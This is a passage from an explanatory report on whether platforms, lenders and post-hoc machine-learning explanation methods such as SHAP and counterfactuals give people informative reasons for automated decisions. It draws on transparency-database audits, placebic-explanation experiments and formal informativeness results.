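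Both Trujillo and colleagues and Ranucci and colleagues recommend making more of the detailed fields compulsory. This may not be enough, since the facts field has always been compulsory and Google Shopping and TikTok filled it with boilerplate. A compulsory keyword would be harder to fill with a standard paragraph, but a platform can choose "other" every time, as YouTube has. The Commission would probably also have to restrict the use of "other" or check how often each platform chooses it.

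### Platforms that contradict themselves

The database can't show whether a given reason was true. But large platforms must also publish transparency reports with moderation totals, and researchers have compared these reports with the database. If the totals differ, at least one source is wrong or incomplete, or the platform counted different things in each.

In the first 100 days, X reported in every statement that it had made the decision without automation and had restricted the content on the day the user posted it. Yet its own transparency report for an overlapping period attributed 36.5% of its actions on content and 74.3% of its actions on accounts to automated means. X also classed the content as "synthetic media", a label meant for things like AI-generated images, in 99.8% of its statements. It claimed that the content was illegal in all of them, while the other seven platforms cited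 illegality in less than 1% of theirs.

Automatic removals made up 45% of TikTok's non-ad removals in its own report, but 95% in the database for a partly overlapping period. Facebook and Instagram reported removing most violating content automatically, but recorded none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues think Meta, which owns both, may have counted decisions as only partially automated because people check the system's accuracy afterwards. If so, the mismatch comes from differing definitions, not a false statement. But a statement of reasons has to disclose the use of automation, so users could be misinformed about how the decision was made even if the stated reason for restricting their post was correct.

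The European Commission has since tried to make the two sources comparable by issuing standard report templates, which took effect on 1 July 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first such reports with 630 million statements from the second half of 2025. The totals below cover restrictions the platforms imposed on their own initiative under their terms, and should be the same in both sources.

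| Platform | Statements in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
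| X | None | 20.9 million |

The missing statements limit what anyone can conclude from the text in the database. For YouTube, an analyst would see fewer than one in a hundred of these restrictions and couldn't tell whether the rest had better or worse reasons. Users may still have received explanations, since a platform could have notified them and failed to submit a copy.

X still described almost everything it submitted as synthetic media, and it submitted practically nothing for the first 56 days of the period. But its transparency report was among the best of the eight. In the 2026 study, Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams at X handle the submissions and the report. That would be less sinister than deliberate concealment, but a user whose statement of reasons wrongly describes a human decision is misinformed either way.

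### Facebook's adverts

Andreou and colleagues, in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), tested the explanations Facebook gives users who click "Why am I seeing this ad?" They bought adverts and aimed them at volunteers who had installed a browser extension that collected these explanations. Because the researchers had chosen the targeting criteria themselves, they knew what a full explanation should contain and could check Facebook's against it.

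Researchers who audited Facebook's ad explanations found that they were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. When an advertiser combined several characteristics, such as two interests, Facebook showed the user at most one of them, and it seemed to choose whichever was most common among its users. Some explanations also suggested criteria that the researchers hadn't set.

Choosing the most common characteristic makes the explanation less useful, because that characteristic distinguishes the user least from everyone else. An advertiser could also hide that it was targeting people by a sensitive interest by adding a second criterion that nearly everyone meets, since Facebook would probably show the user only that one. The explanation would be true but omit the more important reason, like the bank's notice that lists recent enquiries but leaves out high balances.

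No one could have found this by reading the explanations alone, however many they collected, because each one looked specific and plausible. But the audit could check only the advertiser's choices. The researchers had no record of how Facebook's software then decided which of the eligible people saw an advert.

The results are also old. In 2023 Meta added information about how people's activity may inform the machine-learning models that select their adverts, and the Digital Services Act now requires platforms to disclose the main parameters used to choose an advert's audience. Advertisers can also leave much of the targeting to Meta's models. A researcher who did so would not know why a particular person saw the advert, so the 2018 method would work less well today.

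### No audit of US credit notices

No one appears to have published an audit of a large set of US adverse action notices. The notices are private letters, and lenders, unlike platforms, don't have to submit copies to a public database.

Most of what the public knows about these explanations comes from regulators, who can demand a lender's records and compare the notices it sent applicants with the decisions it made. But regulators choose which lenders to examine or sue, and they don't publish the notices they read, so their findings can't show how often an ordinary applicant receives a vague or false reason.

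Nobody has published a count of how many notices name a factor such as "length of residence" without saying whether it was too long or too short, how many give one reason and how many give four, or how often lenders write in a reason that isn't on the sample form. Researchers could find out by asking refused applicants to share their letters, much as Dexe and colleagues did with insurance customers.

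Such a collection of letters would still not reveal false reasons like those alleged at the student lender Earnest, because each letter would give a standard reason that looked plausible.

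## How do people respond to explanations without content?

A refused applicant can't see the lender's model and rarely has anyone else's letter to compare with her own. To notice that her letter doesn't explain the decision, she has to read it closely and draw on what she already knows. Researchers have studied whether people notice by giving them placebic explanations, texts that have the form of an explanation but no explanatory content.

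### The photocopier experiment

The idea comes from social psychology, where Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) proposed in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* that people often respond to the form of a message without thinking about its meaning. At the City University of New York's Graduate Center, an experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine and asked to go first. Some heard only the request. Others also heard "because I have to make copies", a placebic reason, meaning that it sounds like a reason but adds no information. The rest heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

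| People who agreed | No reason | "because I have to make copies" | "because I'm in a rush" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large favour | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

Langer and colleagues found that an empty reason worked as well as a real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was large. They concluded that people comply automatically with anything that sounds like a reason when little is at stake, but consider the reason itself when complying takes effort.

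They also tested letters, which are closer to a notice. They posted a pointless five-question survey to doctors and to people picked from the telephone directory. Some cover letters had a familiar form, such as a polite request with a signature, and others had an unusual one, such as a signed demand. Among the doctors, 55% returned the survey after a familiar letter and 32% after an unusual one. The other recipients did not show this pattern, with 20% returning it after a familiar letter and 37% after an unusual one.

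The evidence for the famous copier result is thin. With the empty reason, 14 of 15 people complied, compared with 9 of 15 without a reason, a difference of five people. In *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) calculates that if the small and large favours are combined, the empty reason raised compliance by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 11. He considers the data too noisy to support any firm conclusion.

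Gelman also looked for replications and found a partial one by Folkes (1985), who ran three more studies at copying machines with 82, 42 and 96 people. According to the abstract he quotes, the two that included the original requests did not reproduce the original result. People were also less willing to help someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than someone who said "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reason. Folkes changed some of the wording and conditions, so this wasn't an exact test of the original finding. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", which is a much weaker claim than the popular version that any reason will do.

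### An empty explanation in an app

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested whether the effect also occurs with software. They asked 30 people, all with a background in IT, to use a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Ten saw real ones, which mentioned calories and nutritional values and stated how certain the app was of its recommendation.

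Nine of the ten people in the placebic group agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with all ten in the group with real explanations and only two in the group with none. Eight people in the placebic group felt they had understood how the app processed the data, but none of them agreed strongly. Six people in the group with real explanations felt they had understood, and four of them agreed strongly. Four people in each of these two groups chose the salad, while nobody in the group without explanations did.

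Eiband and colleagues had only ten people per group and described these results without testing them statistically. The placebic texts also had some content. One said that readers would "reach the best result with the recommendation", and the four who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have been responding to that promise rather than to the mere presence of an explanation.

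The real explanations were also fairly generic. Apart from the certainty figure, they described what the app does with everyone's age, weight and height, much like the bank's description of its system in the earlier example. It isn't very surprising that people trusted an app with a generic explanation about as much as one with an empty one.

### Satisfied readers who learned nothing

A stronger test is whether readers can use what an explanation taught them. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 Americans to choose the age at which imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Someone who claims later gets larger monthly payments for fewer years, so the best age depends largely on how long they will live. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the correct ages after each. They then faced ten new cases without help and earned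 a bonus for accuracy.

One group of 63 saw only the correct ages during practice. A second group also saw placebic explanations, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." A third saw what the researchers call actionable explanations, such as "This person has a long lifespan, so they should file later."

According to one placebic text for married couples, each spouse's benefit amount, age and lifespan "work together to determine the best times to file". This is category-level disclosure, which many of the home insurers also used in their replies to GDPR requests.

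On the test, the actionable group was wrong by 2.52 years on average, the group without explanations by 2.87 and the placebic group by 3.05. The actionable group did significantly better than the placebic group, which did about as well as the group without explanations. The actionable group's advantage over the group without explanations was statistically significant for the bonuses people earned but not for their average error, perhaps because everyone could learn something from the correct answers.

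Participants also rated their experience on a seven-point scale. Placebic and actionable explanations were equivalent on only one of the three ratings, satisfaction with the software agent that gave the explanations, although the study's summary calls them "equally satisfying". For satisfaction with the practice session and for how much the explanations seemed to help, Shymanski and colleagues could show neither a difference nor an equivalence. Placebic explanations also didn't make people more satisfied with the practice session than no explanation did. The ratings therefore didn't reveal which group had learned more, as the test did, but they also don't show that empty text pleases people.

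People who made smaller errors did give higher ratings, both for their satisfaction with the practice session (a correlation of 0.39) and for how much the explanations had helped (0.32).

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in two language models used as stand-ins for human readers. Written explanations of electricity forecasts made the models report more confidence but didn't improve their accuracy on any of five tasks. This result is not evidence about how people read explanations.

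### Noticing the problem and following anyway

Readers can also recognise a bad explanation and still be swayed by the decision that comes with it. Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (*Right, No Matter Why*, 2023) asked 300 Americans to rate how true ten health claims were, before and after seeing the verdict of a simulated AI fact-checker. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdict, "true" or "false". Another also saw poor reasons, which were vague, supported the opposite verdict or concerned something irrelevant, such as cats when the claim was about humans. A third saw the verdict with plausible reasons written by ChatGPT.

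Of the people who saw poor reasons, 42% complained about the quality of the advice. Yet between 41% and 79% of the whole group moved towards the fact-checker's verdict, depending on the claim. The range was similar for people who saw no reasons (43% to 67%), so the poor reasons added little to the verdict's effect.

Plausible reasons were more persuasive than poor reasons or bare verdicts, even when the verdict was wrong. For three of the five claims with wrong verdicts, most people started with the right answer. Plausible reasons turned the majority against the right answer on all three claims. Poor reasons did so on one, and bare verdicts on none. How much people said they trusted the system predicted only moderately, at best, how far they changed their minds.

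A refusal letter conveys the bank's judgment as well as a reason for it, so an applicant may think the stated reason is weak and still conclude that the bank must have had a good one.

### When empty explanations backfire

In other experiments, bad explanations made people trust a system less. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) analysed 286 responses from people who sorted tweets into offensive and inoffensive with the help of software. The software highlighted either the words that had determined its answer, random words, or nothing. When the software was right 76% of the time, highlighting random words lowered its average trust score from 2.6 to 2.2, while highlighting the words that had determined its answer left it unchanged.

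When the software was right 97% of the time, both kinds of highlighting lowered the trust score from 3.0 to 2.7. But when people had classified a tweet correctly and the software then got it wrong, they switched to the wrong answer 36% of the time with faithful highlighting and 6% of the time without any. Those percentages are unreliable because the software was rarely wrong, but they are still a reason not to treat stated trust as a measure of behaviour.

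*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated the accuracy of image-recognition software when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues), people tried to tell winning Eurovision songs from losing ones with an AI's help. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave a bogus explanation than when it gave none. Shymanski and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bingjie Liu in which explanations without content raised trust only if people thought they came from a human.

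A likely reason for the mixed results is that people can spot a bad explanation more easily when they can judge the case themselves. Anyone can see that "the" is an odd word to highlight in an offensive tweet, and most people have opinions about songs. But few people know the best age to claim a pension, and a refused applicant usually doesn't know how a lender weighs card balances against recent enquiries. She would probably notice an obviously irrelevant explanation, but might well accept a list of the data the lender used.

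### Explanations that leave out the objectionable part

Knowing the subject doesn't help people if the explanation conceals the problem. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) asked law students which facts about a defendant a model should use to advise judges on bail. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted previous time in jail and past failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two.

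They also wrote three sets of simple rules to explain the model. Each set reproduced at least 97% of the model's predictions, even if it left out race or gender, because other facts about a defendant are correlated with race and gender. Each of the 41 students in the main test saw either the model itself or one of the three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to use it.

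| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender? | Mentions jail and missed court dates? | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | No | No | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | No | Yes | 88% |

Lakkaraju and Bastani call the students "domain experts", which overstates their expertise, and only about ten of them saw each version. But the differences are very large. The students read the rules carefully, applied a sensible test and got the wrong answer because the explanation omitted what they were looking for. A warning that the explanations showed only correlations did not prevent this.

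Six other students could question the model through an interactive tool, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that readers judge a model better when they can ask about what worries them.

These explanations were specific and readable, so they weren't placebic. They resemble the letters that the student lender Earnest allegedly sent when its list of available reasons didn't include the real one.

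### What legal experts found missing

In *The explanation dialogues*, nine specialists in the GDPR completed a questionnaire about two imaginary customers whom a bank's model had refused credit, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. Each expert judged three of four kinds of explanation that were supposed to satisfy the GDPR, and between them the experts found something missing from all four.

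The first explanation was a chart of the factors that mattered most across all customers. The experts wanted it to refer to the customer's own case, and one also wanted to know what data the bank had trained the model on and what threshold made a customer high-risk. They mostly considered the chart useless for contesting a refusal.

Experts had more mixed views of a chart showing how much each factor had contributed to the customer's own result. One thought it would at least show customers where to inquire further, but others found it too difficult and wanted plain text. Most thought customers could not use it to check whether the decision was lawful and fair.

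Counterfactual examples did somewhat better. A small majority thought they would help a customer contest the decision. One expert said that they seemed "great to make a customer happy", since the customer could improve the listed factors and apply again, but that they didn't help anyone assess the risk of discrimination.

The last kind of explanation gave one rule that led to the refusal and another that would have led to approval. The experts couldn't tell from the rules what would happen if another circumstance also changed. One of the hidden assumptions that Barocas and colleagues describe is that other circumstances stay the same.

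In two interviews, experts stressed that the explanations also lacked a justification. The explanations described how the model had reached its result but not why the bank was entitled to decide that way. One expert said that the arguments a person would want to make "are not the lines of argumentation" in most of these explanations. Similarly, the court in Wiesbaden later required SCHUFA to say why the data it used help to predict repayment. A counterfactual doesn't include such a justification, because it shows an applicant how to satisfy the bank's rule but not whether the rule is reasonable.

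The opinions of nine experts can't settle what the GDPR requires, and these nine often disagreed. The researchers asked them only to rate the explanations. The model had mistakenly refused one of the two imaginary customers, who was a good risk, but the experts judged the explanations much the same in both cases. Since nobody asked them to use the explanations to find the mistake, the study can't show whether any of them would have helped.

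### From the laboratory to a refused applicant

None of the participants in these experiments had lost a loan, a job or an account. In the copier experiment, the closest comparison is the request for a large favour, where giving an empty reason had no effect. If that result is reliable, someone who has just lost something important will read more carefully than a volunteer planning lunch for a fictional person. But careful reading helps only if the letter says how the decision was made, or if the reader knows enough to notice that it doesn't.

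Most of the experiments also measured whether people trusted a system or followed its advice. A refused applicant has no advice to follow, but she needs to be able to find an error in her record, contest the decision or choose a sensible next step. The Social Security test comes closest to measuring whether people can choose a next step, because participants had to apply what they had learned to new cases. Its results suggest that a list of data wouldn't help the card applicant decide whether to pay down her balances or wait for her enquiries to stop counting.

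None of the experiments tested whether an empty explanation discourages people from complaining. The European court cases and fines can't show this either, because they began with people who did complain.

Customer satisfaction would be weak evidence that a bank's notices comply with the law, even if the survey were honest. In the Social Security study, satisfaction depended more on how well people had done than on which explanation they had read. Approved customers would therefore probably rate almost any letter favourably, and refused customers might rate even a good one poorly. Asking whether the letter was easy to understand is no better if people feel they have understood a text that explains nothing, as most of the nutrition app's placebic group did.

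Surveys can still reveal some problems. Many people in the fact-checking study complained about irrelevant reasons, so a bank could learn from its customers that a letter is confusing or irrelevant, but not that a clear and plausible letter gives the wrong reason. To find out whether a notice informs people, the bank would have to ask them to use it, for example to identify what counted against them, and compare their answers with its own records.

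## Do technical explanation methods produce informative explanations?

If a bank's model is too complex for a points table, the bank can run a second program that generates an explanation after the model has produced a decision. Computer scientists call such programs post-hoc explanation methods. They are an attractive way for companies to meet a duty to explain decisions because they work on almost any model and don't require a company to simplify or disclose its model.

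### How the methods work

SHAP gives each input a number for how far it moved this person's result away from the average result. It uses the same averaging that Nair and colleagues propose for ranking the reasons for a refusal, but compares the person with a whole population instead of one reference applicant. The numbers add up to the whole difference:

$$\Phi_1(x)+\dots+\Phi_d(x)=f(x)-E(f(X))$$

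Here *f(x)* is the model's output for person *x*, *E(f(X))* is the average output across a comparison population, and each Φ is the SHAP value of one of the *d* inputs.

With the bank's points table, the card applicant's SHAP values are −20 for balances and −10 for enquiries. These match the gaps from Regulation B's comparison with all applicants because each deduction in a points table depends on only one factor. In a complex model, the SHAP value for balances can also depend on everything else in her file.

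A counterfactual method searches for a file similar to the applicant's that the model would approve. If the method found the closest such file, the applicant would also know that the model refuses every file closer to her own. But Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that practical programs stop at a nearby file with a different outcome. Nothing guarantees that this file is the closest, so she learns only the model's decision on that one file.

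Gradients and anchors are two other common kinds of explanation. A gradient measures how fast the applicant's score would change if an input changed very slightly from its current value. An anchor is a rule that covers her case, such as "the model refuses people with balances above $5,000 and at least three recent enquiries", together with the share of matching files for which the rule holds.

### A mathematical test

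Günther and colleagues asked whether such explanations give the reader any information beyond the decision. Their definition starts with the set *F* of models the reader considers possible. The reader learns the model's result for one person, *x₀*, and discards every model that would have given a different result. The reader then receives the explanation and discards every remaining model for which it would be wrong.

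$$F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in F:\ g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

$$F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in F_{\text{predict}}:\ \text{the explanation is also correct for } g\}$$

Günther and colleagues call an explanation "non-trivial" if it rules out at least one model the bank could have used to decide. Such an explanation is informative in the ordinary sense, but it might rule out only a few odd models without helping the reader understand anything else. They therefore call an explanation informative only if the remaining models are less complex as a set.

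They measure this with Rademacher complexity, a standard tool from the theory of machine learning. Draw *n* files at random and toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1. Then find the model in the set whose outputs best match those meaningless labels, and record how well it does. The average over many repetitions is the complexity of the set:

$$R_n(F)=E_x\,E_\sigma\,\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)$$

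where the *xᵢ* are the random files and the *σᵢ* the coin tosses. A set with only one model in it has a complexity of zero, because one fixed model can't match coin tosses except by luck. If a set contains a model to match any labels at all, then knowing that the bank's model belongs to the set doesn't help anyone predict how the bank would treat other people. An explanation passes the test if

$$R_n(F_{\text{explain}})<R_n(F_{\text{predict}})$$

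An explanation that only restates the outcome is uninformative. If a bank tells an applicant "You did not meet our criteria", the statement is perfectly faithful, but it is correct for every model that would have refused her, so it rules out none of them. A reason that the bank invents without looking at its model is also uninformative, as is a list of data sent to someone who already knew which records the bank uses.

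### One answer from a flexible model

More specific explanations can also be uninformative. Suppose a model that considers only card balances refuses an applicant who owes $5,000, and the bank tells her it would have approved her at $2,000. The conclusions she can draw from this depend on what she knows about the model.

| Balance | If the model is a single cut-off | If the model can treat every amount differently |
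|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Approved | Unknown |
| $2,000 | Approved | Approved |
| $3,000 | Unknown | Unknown |
| $4,000 | Unknown | Unknown |
| $5,000 | Refused | Refused |

If the model uses a single cut-off, an applicant who is told she would be approved with a balance of $2,000 can infer that she would also be approved with any lower balance. She can't infer anything about other balances if the model is completely flexible, and the bank could truthfully send this explanation even if it would refuse her at $1,999.

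If only five balances were possible, the flexible set would still shrink a little, because some other applicants would owe exactly $2,000. But real files combine dozens of inputs, some of which, like income, vary almost continuously, so the chance that another applicant has exactly the file in the counterfactual is practically zero. The remaining models can match coin tosses for everyone else as well as before, so the complexity doesn't fall.

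A gradient can even point the wrong way. Suppose a score falls by 2 points for every $100 owed. Adding a small wave that rises and falls by one point every $50 changes nobody's score by more than a point, but it changes the slopes greatly. If the applicant's balance is where the wave rises most steeply, the gradient is positive, even though owing much more would lower the score.

| | Straight line | Line with a small wave |
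|---|---|---|
| Slope at her balance, per extra $100 owed | −2 points | About +11 points |
| Effect of repaying $1,000, judging by the slope | +20 points | About −106 points |
| Actual effect of repaying $1,000 | +20 points | +20 points |

No bank would add such a wave on purpose, but a complex model can pick up similar irregularities. Günther and colleagues note that researchers often find noisy gradients in image classifiers trained without constraints.

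### What restores the information

The mathematical results follow the same pattern for each kind of explanation. They mostly concern models that are either differentiable functions, which have a well-defined slope everywhere, or decision trees, which sort people through a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree's depth is the largest number of questions anyone has to answer.

| Explanation | Fails if the model could be | Passes if |
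|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | Slopes are limited and change slowly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a limited depth |
| Nearby counterfactual | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous or differentiable function | The tree has a limited depth, or the output changes no faster than a known rate and the bank discloses the score at the counterfactual |
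| Closest counterfactual | – | It passes even for the families in the row above |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | It passes even for trees of any depth |

The result for SHAP is the most surprising, because SHAP considers how the model treats many other people. But at least for trees, the applicant's SHAP values depend only on the average output and on files that share at least one value exactly with hers. A tree deep enough to single out tiny groups of people can therefore produce the required SHAP values and still give any result to the other people in a random sample.

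SHAP fails to give informative explanations even for a model that adds up one contribution per input, if each contribution can come from a tree of any depth. This is true even though SHAP recovers each contribution in such a model exactly, apart from a constant. So a bank can't assume that its explanations are informative just because its model is "simple" in some loose sense.

A company with a complex model can also state how much an applicant's details can change before the explanation stops holding. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to an imaginary loan applicant who is 32, earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. The bank says she needs $14,000 in the account. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. Her plan assumes that the advice will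 still hold when she is two years older and earns more, and that saving more than the required amount won't hurt her application. With a complex model, any of these assumptions could be false.

A counterfactual provably passes the test if the model approves every file in some region around the suggested one, or if the same change would work for everyone in a region around the applicant. It fails if neither is true.

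Their sample "explanation card" comes from a decision tree trained on German credit data. It advises an applicant without savings to save 100 Deutschmarks or more. It also states that housing and other loans make no difference, and that the advice is no longer reliable if the applicant opens a checking account. An ordinary counterfactual would have left out that last condition, though opening a checking account seems a natural step for someone trying to improve their standing with a bank.

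SHAP is harder to repair. In another of their examples, a doctor looks at a chart of SHAP values for age, which seems to show that the predicted risk of heart disease rises with age. But when they raised only the patient's age in the model, the predicted risk fell, because the SHAP values of other inputs can change with age too. Their card for SHAP shows how far the chart could mislead, but sometimes the margin is so wide that the card can only carry a warning not to read the chart this way. A bank in the same position would know that its explanation was unusable but would still have to give the applicant an explanation.

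The guarantees may also be hard to compute. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) studies a related kind of guaranteed explanation and proves that it is computationally hard to produce for single decisions, and that even an approximation with a limited error is impossible in general. This doesn't rule out easier cases, such as the tree behind the sample card. Nobody has tested whether the cards help real applicants, which Günther and colleagues leave for future work.

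### Does a notice have to say anything about other cases?

Günther and colleagues (2025) find it hard to imagine that current post-hoc methods could be appropriate under the AI Act. The theorems alone don't establish this, because the test is whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's results for other files, while the applicant wants to know why the bank refused her.

Many explanation duties don't require a description of the whole model. *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* reports four levels of duty that Bibal and colleagues found in the law on private decision-making. A company may have to give the main features behind a decision, all the features, how those features were combined, or an understandable representation of the entire model. The EU's Court of Justice asks for the procedure and principles "actually applied" to reach a specific result, which is closest to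 the third level.

Günther and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that the methods work by probing the model on other files, so their explanations are never about one file alone. They also think one can judge a method only by how its explanations of different cases fit together. Those are good reasons for researchers to use the test, but they don't show that a notice must pass it to be lawful.

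How the applicant wants to use the explanation matters more. If the bank says that three missed payments counted against her and one of them isn't hers, she can have the record corrected. She doesn't need to know how the model treats anyone else to do that, so an explanation can fail the test and still help her find an error.

If she wants to reapply, the theorems cover her case directly, because she needs to know how the model will treat next year's file, which will almost never match the counterfactual exactly.

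If she suspects discrimination, she needs to know how the model would treat the same file with a different sex or ethnicity. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* argues that a good explanation should show which changes within her control would have led to approval, and also that belonging to a different group or changing irrelevant behaviour would not have.

This requires answers about files other than her present one, but not knowledge of the whole model. If she applies again, those answers have to hold across the range of files she might realistically have by then. The mathematical test is a poor check of this, because an explanation passes if it is reliable in any region, however small. Günther and colleagues accept that their test shows only whether an explanation contains information, not how much or whether a person could use it.

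Another objection is that no real bank would use a model as erratic as the theorems allow. Günther and colleagues (2026) concede that this may be unlikely, but reply that an applicant can't assume her bank's model is better behaved. That seems right, and it suggests an easy remedy. As Nair and colleagues recommend, the bank could constrain its model so that less debt, fewer enquiries and so on never lower a score. It could then tell applicants that it has done so. An applicant would know that if the model approves one file, it also approves every file at least as good on every factor. She would learn little about her case from a general description of the system alone, but this one would make her counterfactual much more useful.

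### Explanations from an interested party

The theorems hold even for a bank that means well. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, consider a bank that doesn't want the applicant to contest its decision. They argue that post-hoc methods offer so many defensible choices that such a bank can pick a convenient explanation without lying.

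Researchers ran four explanation methods on the same decision by a model with 12 inputs. SHAP attributed a large share of the decision to the first input, while DiCE, a counterfactual tool, attributed the most to the ninth. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, a common type of complex model had more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. A bank could choose one that mentions savings and leave out one that mentions age.

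The company also chooses the comparison population for SHAP. In a constructed example with two groups of people, Bordt and colleagues compared a person first with their own group and then with everyone. The change moved almost all the credit for the decision from one input to the other.

Explanations can also depend on the choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (which combines the results of many decision trees) performed about equally well and agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even when their predictions were the same. On the credit data, for a typical applicant about whom two models agreed, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for the other. An applicant who makes the changes described in a counterfactual may therefore still be rejected if the bank replaces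 its model before they reapply.

A reader also cannot judge an explanation by how sensible it looks. Bordt and colleagues trained one model properly on breast cancer data, reaching 96% accuracy, and another of the same kind on random labels. The two models' SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

They conclude that a complex model has no single true reason for its decision, so to some degree nobody can contest the reason a company gives. This goes a little too far, because an examiner with access to the model can still show that a counterfactual doesn't work or that the model never used a stated input. Lawmakers could also remove much of the company's choice by specifying the method and the comparison group in advance, even if they couldn't prove that their choices were the best. US credit rules instead accept two ranking methods that can give different results.

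Bordt and colleagues also argue that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the company's explanations and test the model directly. That is sound advice for a regulator, but a refused applicant can't query the model and has to rely on whatever explanation the company chose.

### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) are more hopeful in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, including whether an explanation names only inputs that mattered, whether it misses any that did, whether it is short, and whether similar cases get similar explanations. They decided from the text of the AI Act which properties each article requires. For Article 86, they gave full weight to accuracy, stability and brevity, and half weight to resistance to manipulation.

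The ratings give each method a score between 0 and 1 for each article. For Article 86, SHAP scores highest, at 0.80, followed by anchors at 0.68. LIME, a popular method that approximates the model near one case, scores only 0.40.

SHAP can score well on the seven properties and still fail the mathematical test, because none of them measures whether an explanation adds information beyond the decision itself. "Your score was below our limit," for example, is true, stable and short, but adds no such information. The ratings are also matters of judgment. Sovrano and colleagues had ChatGPT propose a first set, then changed every one after reviewing the research. They rated SHAP 4 out of 5 for stability, but in one of the heart disease examples, patients of almost the same age had SHAP values for age with opposite signs.

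The researchers checked whether the ranking depends on the weight they gave each legal requirement, and it stayed the same when they changed the weights by up to 0.2. They didn't report a similar check on the ratings. They say that a high score isn't proof of compliance and offer the scores as a guide to choosing between methods. The scores are useful for that, particularly as a warning against LIME, but a company can't cite a score of 0.80 as evidence that its notices inform anyone.

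### Justifications instead of explanations

All these methods describe how a model reached its result. Górski argues that a refused applicant also needs a justification, meaning reasons why the result is right. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge, for example, defends a ruling by setting out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, and isn't expected to describe the brain activity behind it.

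Górski argues that a bank shouldn't be able to justify a decision just by reporting a credit bureau's score, just as a Polish court can't justify a judgment only by reporting that its expert has decided. He calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" because they comply with the law on paper without helping the consumer.

A justification would give the applicant something to dispute. Suppose a bank tells her that her address lowered her score by 12 points. She can check that the address is correct, but she has no way to dispute the 12 points. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to base their assessments on relevant financial and economic information that is necessary and proportionate. If the bank also had to say why her address is relevant to repaying a loan, she could argue that it isn't. The legal experts in *The explanation dialogues* found this kind of reason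 missing from the explanations they read. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) also favours explanations as arguments that people can challenge, though it presents their superiority as a hypothesis.

A skilled writer can justify almost any refusal. If the model refused an applicant because of her address, the bank could still defend the refusal by pointing to her card balances, which are a respectable reason to deny credit. Górski rightly warns that technical explanations aren't always faithful to the model, but a justification without a technical explanation has even less connection to what the model did. The bank would have to establish which inputs determined the refusal and then justify using them.

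### Using a simpler model

A bank could avoid many of these problems by using a model that it can explain directly, such as a points table. It could then work out a counterfactual by arithmetic, and it wouldn't need a comparison group to say how many points an applicant lost on each factor. Günther and colleagues recount that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called in 2019 for an end to post-hoc explanations in high-stakes decisions because they can be "misleading and often wrong".

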